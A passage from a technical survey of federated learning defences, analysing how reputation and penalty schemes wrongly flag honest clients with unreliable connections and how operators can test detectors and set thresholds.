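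$$\frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if the change is unusually large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. A flag sets the client's counter to $M$, and each clean round lowers it by one. While the counter is above zero, the client's update gets a reduced weight. When it reaches zero, the client returns to full weight.

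This limits the harm from false alarms. If the server flags an honest client at random in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the client's weight is reduced in a fraction $1-(1-q)^M$ of rounds. With $M = 5$ and $q = 10\%$, that is 41% of rounds. If the reduced weight is 0.2, the client's average weight is 0.67. At $q = 40\%$, the average falls to 0.26. It never drops to zero, whereas a reputation under FLARE's update rule can.

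On MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, *FL-LTD* reached 84% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 41% for plain averaging. This result is hard to interpret because Bhaskar and colleagues describe the attack as false reporting of the training loss, which plain averaging does not use. False reports alone could not have harmed plain averaging, so either the attacker also changed its updates or something else lowered the accuracy. An attacker who poisons its update but reports a believable loss would avoid detection.

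An honest client can fail the test by missing rounds. If losses fall by 10% per round and a client misses six rounds, its next report will be 52% lower than its last. The server should divide the change by the number of rounds missed, or compare the client with others over the same period. It should lower the counter only after a clean, complete update. Otherwise, an attacker can wait out the penalty offline.

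Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, combine the current round's test with a longer memory. The server measures how far each client's model lies from the geometric median of all the models and converts the distance into a factor $\phi$. The factor is 1 up to a lower threshold, falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at an upper threshold. The reputation $r$ is a moving average of $\phi$:

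$$r \leftarrow \rho\, r + (1-\rho)\,\phi, \qquad \text{weight} \propto r\,\phi .$$

Because the weight is a product, a model that fails the current test completely gets zero weight, even if its client has a good history. A borderline model with $\phi = 0.3$ gets a weight of 0.3 if its client has a perfect history and 0.12 if the client's reputation is 0.4. A client can regain a lost reputation. With $\rho = 0.9$, ten good rounds raise it from 0.1 to 0.69. The formula has no term for absence, so it fits the two-score design as long as the server leaves $r$ unchanged when no complete model arrives.

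Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method on traffic from a 5G test network, with ten clients learning to recognise attacks on it. In the component tests, where 70% of the clients were malicious, the full method reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the distance test alone and 78.5% for reputation alone. The gap suggests that each part catches malicious behaviour the other misses.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper claims. If the seven malicious clients among the ten sent identical models, they would form a majority and their model would become the geometric median, so the result depends on the attackers not coordinating that closely. The paper also states that every improvement is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but six of its nine p-values are above 0.05, including 0.66 for the comparison with Krum.

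In the threshold tests, keeping the lower threshold at 3 and raising the upper one from 7 to 10 and then 20 reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 94.6% and then 72.6%. The likelier explanation is that more malicious models got through, since a higher threshold penalises fewer clients under the paper's formula. Sheikhi and colleagues instead attribute the drop to excessive penalties for honest clients. An operator who widens the range to accommodate unusual honest updates also risks letting in more malicious ones. None of the tests included network delays, which Sheikhi and colleagues leave to future work.

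### Slow recovery and the cost of being absent

The reputation system in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* deliberately makes trust slow to earn. Every peer starts with a reputation of zero. In the experiments, a good update raised its creator's reputation by 0.005, and a bad one lowered it by 0.01. A peer that switched from mostly bad updates to only good ones took about 260 training rounds to reach the average reputation of good peers.

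The paper says that dropping out does not disrupt learning, and its rules do not directly penalize it. But a peer that loses its connection after sending a good update may miss the exchange in which it claims its reward. Absence also lowers reputation indirectly. Whenever a peer's reputation exceeds 1, the system divides all reputations by the highest one, so that peers cannot keep their status after they stop contributing. If the top peer earns 0.005 every round, an absent peer's reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.49 after 100 rounds.

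This affects an honest peer with a poor connection much as counting failures as bad would. If we ignore the smaller rewards for forwarding other peers' updates, a peer that delivers a good update in a fraction $f$ of rounds ends up with a reputation of about $f$. At $f = 0.3$, the model manager would discard roughly a fifth of its updates without examining them. Instead of rescaling everyone's total, dividing each peer's rewards by the number of updates it delivered would remove this effect, but free-riders could then keep their status too.

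### Choosing a penalty

| Penalty | Effect on an honest client after a false alarm | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced weight | Keeps some influence and can recover | Continue to attack with less force |
| Probation: the server tests updates but does not use them | Spends battery and data with no influence for a while | Send good updates until probation ends |
| Decay of old evidence | Old mistakes stop counting | Wait for, or work off, a bad record |
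| Permanent exclusion | Never returns | Rejoin if new identities are cheap |

Reduced weight is the easiest penalty to justify when the evidence is weak, because a mistake does little harm. Probation suits a client whose updates the server would otherwise refuse. It lets the client supply new evidence, which avoids the lockout that FLARE's algorithm, as printed, allows. An operator could reserve one invitation in twenty for clients on probation.

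Decay gives old updates less weight, so a client's integrity score responds faster when its behavior changes. Suppose a client has sent 100 good updates when malware takes over the device. With $a = 0.5$ and $W = 2$, its score falls below 0.5 only after 101 bad updates. If the server multiplies the counts of good and bad updates by 0.9 before adding each new result, the score falls below 0.5 after seven. Decay also helps an honest client with a long bad record, perhaps from a faulty sensor that its owner has replaced, because seven good updates bring its score back above 0.5.

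Old evidence should decay with each complete update, not with each round or day. Otherwise a client with a poor connection gradually loses its good record, and an attacker can lose a bad one by staying away. The server still has some reason to discount very old evidence, since a phone that returns after a year may have a new owner or new software. It can do this by shrinking the good and bad counts together, which moves the score towards $a$ and makes it less certain.

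Permanent exclusion works best where identities are hard to replace. A hospital cannot easily rejoin under another name, and the operator can call its staff before deciding. Where new identities are easy to create, exclusion mostly affects honest clients, who have no reason to create one. Permanent exclusion should require strong evidence of behavior that a poor connection could not cause, such as repeated conflicting commitments that the operator has investigated.

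### Attackers who appear rarely

An attacker can avoid a bad record by taking part so rarely that the server learns little about it. Counting failed deliveries as uncertainty makes this easier. With $a = 0.5$, a client that fails to deliver 80% of its updates and poisons all the rest has a reputation of 0.4. That is above some of the thresholds Kang and colleagues tested, although their simulated links failed at most 40% of the time. The integrity score does better, because four bad updates and no good ones lower it to 0.17 however many rounds the client misses. But the server still trusts the attacker's first update as much as any newcomer's.

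One countermeasure is to weight clients by belief alone, $\text{good}/(\text{good}+\text{bad}+2)$, so that uncertainty adds nothing to the weight. A newcomer has a weight of 0, which rises to 0.33 after one good update and 0.83 after ten. This stops an attacker from immediately doing harm with a new identity. It would be useless in a phone network where most clients take part once, because nearly all the updates would have no weight.

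A limit on the combined weight of unproven clients is less drastic. Suppose 12 clients have good records and eight are new. The newcomers would normally have 40% of the weight. If the server limits them to 20%, each newcomer has 2.5% and each established client has 6.7%. An attacker who adds 100 new identities cannot raise the newcomers' combined weight above 20%, whereas without the limit it would rise to 90%.

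This protection also limits the eight honest newcomers, who each have less than half the weight of an established client even when nobody attacks. If the 100 false identities join, the eight share the 20% with them and have only 1.5% between them. Clients with poor connections also stay unproven for longer. If the server requires ten complete updates, a client that delivers half the time needs about 20 invitations instead of ten. The server can use the availability score to identify such a client and invite it twice as often until it has ten results.

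The limit has no effect in a federation where every client is unproven, because they all have the same status. The server then has to rely on norm limits and robust aggregation in each round, and on some control over who can join.

### Alternating between good and bad updates

An attacker can also build a good record and then attack occasionally. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that this could succeed against their method and suggest forgetting factors as a remedy. The case Kang and colleagues tested is fairly easy because the client misbehaved 80% of the time once it started.

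A more careful attacker might poison one update in five. Even if the tests catch every attack, its integrity score settles near 0.8. An honest client whose unusual data fail the tests 20% of the time gets the same score, and no rule based only on these counts can tell the two apart. Forgetting good results faster than bad ones lowers both scores. If each update multiplies the good count by 0.9 and the bad count by 0.97, both scores fall to about 0.54, compared with 0.75 when both counts are multiplied by 0.9. The same change lowers the score of an honest client that fails 10% of the time from 0.83 to 0.70.

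The server should limit how much influence a client can gain from a good record. If reputation never raises a client above normal weight, an attacker who behaves well for months among twenty equal clients still contributes at most a twentieth of the average. The server should also run the current round's tests on every client and immediately reduce the weight of any that fail, as Hybrid Reputation Aggregation does. However, an attack that passes those tests counts as a good update and improves the attacker's record.

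### Rejoining under a new identity

A client gains by abandoning its identity and rejoining whenever a newcomer has more influence than it does. If newcomers start with a score of 0.5, every client with more bad updates than good ones has this incentive. The co-utility system removes it by starting everyone at zero, where the model manager discards half of a peer's submissions unseen. But an honest newcomer that earns reputation only from its own updates needs at least 100 good ones to reach 0.5, the level at which the discarding stops. A hospital that trains every day could do that in a few months, while a phone that takes part once a month would need more than eight years.

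Making identities harder to obtain moves the burden from training to registration. The operator can check organisations before they join, or tie each phone's identity to a key in its secure hardware. This burdens honest people too, because an older phone may have no such hardware, and someone who replaces a phone loses its record. A hardware key also lets the server recognise a phone over time, which some operators avoid for privacy reasons.

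### Outsiders who block honest clients

A client's updates may also go missing because someone else is blocking them. In *DROPFL*, Qian, Shen and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the upload channels of some clients but cannot alter their updates. The attacker can block these clients all the time, block them at random to look more like a poor network, or first block those whose data are most valuable to the model. All three attacks lowered accuracy and made training take more rounds. The effect was greater when clients' data differed more. In one such test, blocking the most valuable clients reduced accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%.

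If a reputation system penalises absence, an outsider could get honest clients excluded by blocking their updates, without joining the federation or sending false updates. Suppose an honest client sends 17 good updates and an outsider blocks seven of them. If missing updates count as bad, the client's score falls from 1.0 to 0.59, and if they count as uncertainty with $a = 0.5$, it falls to 0.79. Its integrity score falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, because the server has less evidence.

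When an attacker blocks honest clients' connections, separate scores for unreliability and malice protect those clients' reputations but do not replace their missing data. Blocking also raises malicious clients' share of the updates that arrive, as ordinary connection losses among honest clients do. Because blocking can keep honest newcomers unproven indefinitely, a strict limit on unproven clients gives the attacker more power.

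Encryption makes it harder to block uploads selectively based on their content, but it doesn't hide from the network which device is sending. The server can let clients retry later or through another network, and compare availability across regions and network providers. If previously reliable clients all fail on one provider's network, the operator has reason to investigate that network before judging the clients.

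The server can also require a minimum number of updates from each large group of clients before it changes the model. The outsider could then stop training by blocking one group completely, so the operator needs a time limit after which training continues without that group. The model will learn less from those clients, but their integrity scores will be unchanged when they reconnect.

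## Testing for wrongful penalties and setting the thresholds

The number of honest clients a detector penalizes depends on its error rates and on how many honest and malicious clients there are. When honest clients far outnumber malicious ones, even a detector that rarely flags an honest client can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### How common each kind of client is

The best-known public figures on dropout come from Google's production system and date from 2019. Bonawitz and colleagues reported an average dropout rate of 6% to 10%, along with the outcomes of about 1.5 million training sessions on phones. The phone uploaded its update in time in 75% of sessions, finished training but reported after the server had closed the round in 22%, and was interrupted before it finished training in 2%.

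The 22% is weak evidence of bad connections, because a server that invites 130 phones and stops after 100 replies will turn away up to 30 of them, or 23%, however good their networks are. A rule that counted every late update against its sender would mostly penalize phones because the server invited more than it needed.

Dropout was also higher by day, when people pick up their phones. *Flamingo* (2023), which presents a secure aggregation protocol, adds that the rate depends on the server's timeout, since a longer wait loses fewer clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) tests another such protocol at dropout rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and calls all three realistic, citing Google's figures. It supports the higher rates by noting that only 10,000 of 10 million daily active phones took part at once. This is weak evidence, because the low share reflects eligibility and scheduling, not failures among the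 phones selected. Rates of 30% and 50% are still useful for stress tests.

Estimates of the malicious share vary much more. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker could realistically control up to 0.1% of a large phone federation by tampering with data, and up to 0.01% by breaking into devices and writing the updates directly. Many papers assume 25% or more, which would be at least 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent a botnet, and then keep up with changes to the app, even though someone with that much access could steal bank logins instead.

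This argument depends on the number of devices, so the percentages do not apply to small federations. At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, while 1% of 10,000 phones would cost $2,500.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) separates attacks that take over real clients, usually under 1% of all clients, from attacks that inject fake ones, usually over 10%. Fake clients are plausible where sign-up is weakly protected, but much less so in Gboard or Siri. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1% to 10% as the practical range for the share of malicious clients.

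### Who gets flagged

In a hypothetical federation of 10,000 clients, 100 are malicious, 990 are honest but unreliable, and 8,910 are honest and reliable. A detector catches 90% of the malicious clients but wrongly flags 20% of the unreliable honest clients and 1% of the reliable ones.

| Group | Clients | Flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 24% |
| Honest, unreliable | 990 | 198 | 53% |
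| Honest, reliable | 8,910 | 89 | 24% |

The detector flags about 377 clients, and more than half of them are honest clients with bad connections. Its false-positive rate averages only 2.9% across all honest clients, which obscures the 20% rate among those with bad connections.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many clients are malicious. It would be 3% with 10 malicious clients and 78% with 1,000.

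Handling unreliable clients better helps more than slightly improving the attack detector. If delivery checks and allowances for staleness cut the false-positive rate for unreliable clients from 20% to 1%, the share of flags that fall on malicious clients would double to 48%. Catching every attacker instead would raise that share only to 26%.

Waiting for a second flag also helps, but only if the errors are independent. In that case, 81 attackers, 40 unreliable clients and one reliable client would get two flags, so two-thirds of those flagged twice would be malicious. If the same 198 unreliable clients are flagged every time because their connections stay bad, only 29% of those flagged twice would be malicious.

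### A test plan

The operator should test faults alone, attacks alone, and then both together. With faults alone, every flag is a mistake, so the operator can measure the false-positive rate directly. Testing attacks alone gives the detection rate under ideal conditions. The combined test shows whether attackers make honest clients look worse, for instance by shifting the median that the server compares every client against.

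*Flotilla* (2025) tested its federated learning framework with faults but no attacks. The researchers killed 89 of 208 clients during a run, and final accuracy stayed almost the same, at about 57%. The clients all held similar data, so the remaining clients could make up for the data that was lost. The killed clients never returned, so the test could not show how a scoring system treats a client that does.

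| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of losses | Random | In bursts |
| Who has the bad connections | Clients chosen at random | Clients with unusual data |
| Attackers' connections | Better than average | As bad as the worst honest clients' |

At the same average loss rate, a client completes far more uploads if its losses come in bursts. Suppose a client sends 45 chunks per upload, loses 10% of them and cannot resend. Fewer than 1% of its uploads arrive complete if the losses are independent, compared with about 70% if they come in bursts averaging 20 chunks. Bursts that last several rounds also affect penalties. A rule that bans a client after three flags in a row will rarely ban one that fails independently in a fifth of its rounds, since any given three rounds all fail only 0.8% of the time. But it will ban a client whose failures come in runs of five whenever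 a run occurs.

For the second factor, the tester can keep the same loss rates and change only which clients get them. If 20 of 100 clients hold nearly all the examples of two classes, one run gives the bad connections to those 20 and another gives them to 20 clients at random. The difference between the runs in accuracy on those two classes is the effect of the correlation. In the three-farm experiment of Huang and colleagues, cutting one site's participation from 50% to 25% lowered accuracy by almost 10%, while dropouts at either of the other sites lowered it by less than 5%. *TFLlib*, a test framework by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, simulates uneven data, slow devices and poor connections together, but it treats device quality and connection quality as unrelated, and cheap phones on weak networks are probably more common than that implies.

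The third factor tests Shejwalkar and colleagues' assumption that dropouts affect honest and compromised clients equally and so leave robustness unchanged. The assumption fails when an attacker has a good connection. The run with bad connections covers attackers who hide among unreliable clients, and it should include some who choose when to drop out. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes malicious clients that withdraw at critical stages of training to disrupt it.

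The number of clients limits how precisely these runs can measure the false-positive rate. If a simulation has 20 clients and two of them are unreliable, the rate for unreliable clients is based on only those two, however many rounds it runs. Even if the server wrongly bans none of 100 unreliable clients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence).

### What to measure

The first measure is the false-positive rate, calculated separately for reliable and unreliable honest clients. The tester should assign clients to these groups before the test, based on their simulated connections. If the groups were based on the server's availability score instead, a scoring error could put a client in the wrong group.

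Recovery time is the number of rounds from the end of a fault until the client regains, say, 95% of its earlier weight. A plain average can mislead because it leaves out clients that never recover, so the tester should report the median along with the share that never recovered. The tester should also measure recovery time in invitations as well as rounds, since the server may rarely invite some clients.

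The share of influence kept separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the connection. For a group $G$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_t \sum_{i \in G} a_{i,t}}{\sum_t \sum_{i \in G} a^{0}_{i,t}},$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s share of the total weight in round $t$, and $a^0_{i,t}$ is its share in a second run with the same faults but no penalties. Suppose ten of 100 equal clients are unreliable and deliver half their updates. They have 5.3% of the weight without penalties. If the server also halves the weight of whatever they deliver, they have 2.7%, so they keep about half of the influence their connections had left them.

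The last measure is the model's accuracy on the affected clients' data, including data from clients the server has excluded. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google acknowledge that training only on unmetered networks may bias the model, since in some countries most people rarely have access to one. They relied on live comparisons between models to detect any harm, and had seen none. But an operator making such comparisons has to report results for small groups separately, because an overall average can hide their losses.

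### What ByzFL covers

The attack half of this plan needs little new code. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library with about nine robust aggregation rules, several attacks and adjustable non-IID data. One configuration file sets the number of Byzantine clients, the attacks and the defences, and the library runs every combination and draws heatmaps of the results.

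The paper does not describe lost chunks, late updates, disconnections or false-positive rates for individual clients. A tester would have to put a fault simulator between the clients and the server, and store old model versions so that late clients can train on them. Clients would also need lasting identities, connection profiles and scores that carry over from round to round. ByzFL's aggregation rules work on plain vectors outside its training pipeline, so the tester can reuse them unchanged.

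The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean do not flag clients, so the tester could record how often each method discards each client's values and compare the rates for honest clients with stable and unstable connections.

The optimised attacks search a range of strengths for the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average. The tester should run this search after the fault simulator has removed chunks, because otherwise the attack is tuned to updates that the server never receives.

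ByzFL's headline measure is also unsuitable for this purpose. It takes the model's highest accuracy during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these figures. A model that reaches 80% and later collapses to 10% still counts as 80%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds and report the variation, which would reveal the collapse. Their tests use no defences, so they produce no false positives to count.

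Network faults are easier to simulate with other tools, such as the Flower setup that Mwanje and colleagues used. There is still no test that combines these faults with ByzFL's attacks and tracks individual clients.

### How false positives lowered honest clients' scores

In August 2026, *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* reported how often several defences rejected honest clients and how the rejections affected those clients' reputations. Six of the 20 clients were malicious. The table shows the results for Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data under A3FL, a backdoor attack that optimises its own trigger. R2-NNM, the study's own method, averages each update with its nearest neighbours before applying MultiKrum.

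| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected | Average honest score | Average malicious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM | 96% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| MultiKrum | 96% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| FLAME | 96% | 41% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| SSMTD | 97% | 47% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The first four defences catch almost the same share of attackers but differ widely in how they treat honest clients. Honest clients score best under DeepSight because it flags no one, so an operator has to check both columns.

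The study's simulation gave all honest clients the same chance of rejection, and their scores fell by about 0.07 for every ten-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate. By that trend, a client rejected in 60% of rounds because of its connection would score about 0.56, well below the average of 0.80 for MultiKrum. The study did not test connection faults, so its results don't show whether such clients exist.

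Many of these rejections occurred because MultiKrum kept 13 of the 20 updates in every round and therefore always rejected seven. With no attackers, that is 35% of honest clients, the same rate the study measured. If six attackers are active and all are caught, MultiKrum also rejects one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%, the rate the study reports when the attack begins in the first round. Delaying the attack until round 60 raised the rate to 26%. The paper attributes the rise to attackers blending in with honest clients, but the fixed quota would produce most of it anyway, because the server has to fill the quota with honest clients until the attack begins.

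R2-NNM's rate is less certain. Different tests in the study gave rates of 26%, about 16% and 13% for what appear to be the same data and attack. The number of neighbours may explain the difference, since changing only that number moved the rate from 28% to 12%.

### Counting unstable clients as attackers

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what it costs an operator to misjudge the number of Byzantine clients. With $n$ clients, $f$ actual attackers and an assumed number $\hat f \ge f$, the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to

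$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f},$$

multiplied by how much the honest clients' updates differ. If $\hat f < f$, the error can be unlimited.

Suppose 20 clients include two attackers and three honest clients with unstable connections. If the operator counts all five as Byzantine, the bound is $5/(20-2-5) = 0.38$. If the server instead leaves out the three unstable clients' incomplete updates for the round and assumes two attackers among the remaining 17 clients, the bound falls to $2/(17-2-2) = 0.15$, which is 40% as large.

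The same paper tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. The attackers sent random vectors.

| Assumed attackers | None present, very different data | None present, more similar data | Four present, very different data | Four present, more similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 78.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 76.8% | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 54.6% | 74.2% |
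| 7 | 43.4% | 75.0% | 43.7% | 72.5% |

If an operator has four unstable clients and no attackers but sets the assumed number of attackers to four, the model would lose 17 points of accuracy when the clients' data differ greatly, but only two when the data are more similar. Underestimating the number is worse. When there are four attackers, assuming three instead of four lowers accuracy from 54.6% to 11.5%, which is close to guessing.

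The operator therefore should not just pick a low number. The operator can safely leave unstable clients out of the count only if the server removes their damaged updates before computing the trimmed mean.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let $C_A$ be the cost of letting an attacker through and $C_H$ the cost of penalising an honest client. If the probability that a flagged client is malicious is $p$, a penalty is worthwhile when $p\,C_A > (1-p)\,C_H$, or

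$$p > \frac{C_H}{C_A + C_H}.$$

If missing an attacker does 20 times as much harm as reducing an honest client's weight for one round, the reduction is justified only when more than 1/21 of flagged clients, or about 5%, are malicious. In the invented federation, 24% are malicious, so a temporary reduction is justified. If a permanent ban does 50 times as much harm to an honest client as the reduction, and the harm from a missed attacker stays the same, the threshold rises to 71%, so the same flag cannot justify a ban. If only ten of the 10,000 clients were attackers, 3% of the flags would be correct, and even the temporary reduction would do more harm than it prevented.

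We can also use the same error weights to choose how strict the detector should be. The next table adds two invented settings to the original one. The weighted total is 20 for each missed attacker plus one for each honest client flagged.

| Setting | Attackers caught | Reliable clients flagged | Unreliable clients flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.2% | 5% | 600 + 67 = 667 |
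| Original | 90% | 1% | 20% | 200 + 287 = 487 |
| Strict | 97% | 5% | 45% | 60 + 891 = 951 |

The original setting results in the least total harm here, and this holds as long as a missed attacker does between about 11 and 86 times as much harm as a false alarm. The operator therefore needs only a rough estimate of this ratio.

The choice is more sensitive to which clients are wrongly penalised. If the unreliable clients hold data that nobody else has, wrongly penalising one of them might count as three units of harm instead of one. The total harm is then 883 under the original setting and 766 under the lenient one, so the lenient setting becomes better.

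Adding up losses client by client is a simplification. One attacker among thousands may do no harm if the server limits the norm of each update, while a group large enough to control the median can ruin the model. An operator who expects coordinated attacks should base $C_A$ on the damage a group could do.

### Running the detector without penalties first

Before a new detector penalizes any clients, the operator can run a trial in which it only records the penalties it would have imposed. This also makes sense after any large change, such as a new threshold, a new model or an expansion into a region with different networks. The trial should cover both day and night, since Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones vary fourfold over 24 hours.

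A trial can reveal mistakes even though nobody knows which clients are malicious. If the operator of the invented federation believes that at most 100 clients are attackers, they should conclude that at least 277 of the 377 flags are wrong. The operator could also see from the availability records that the detector flags about 20% of clients with poor connections and only a few percent of the others. They should be able to explain that gap before turning the penalties on.

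Attackers can still act during the trial, so the server should keep its norm limit or robust aggregation rule in place. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, such rules usually kept accuracy loss below 1% even when 1% of clients were malicious. A trial is harder to justify during a known attack, or in a small federation where a few attackers could outnumber the honest clients.

The warm-up in R2-NNM phases in the influence of reputation, but MultiKrum rejects updates from the first round, so the warm-up is not a trial of this kind.

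Each log entry should record the test the client failed, the measured value and the threshold, whether the update was complete, and which model version the update was based on. Google's system also recorded the last step each phone reached. An error after the upload had begun suggested a network problem, while an error just after training had started suggested a problem with the model. Engineers once learned from these logs that dropout was much higher than they had expected.

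Such records are more useful for diagnosing problems across a whole fleet than for showing that one client is honest. Each phone writes its own records, so a malicious client can report a network error that never happened. Google also left personal information out of its logs and charted them in aggregate, which protects privacy but makes it harder to review a single case.

Staff cannot examine 377 flags every round. They could check a random sample to estimate the error rate, and review every case before banning a client permanently. A hospital can explain a changed scanner or a broken connection over the phone, but with millions of handsets the review has to be automatic, for example through a period of probation. The notice to the client should name the type of problem but not the exact threshold, because an attacker could use it to work out how far to go without being flagged.
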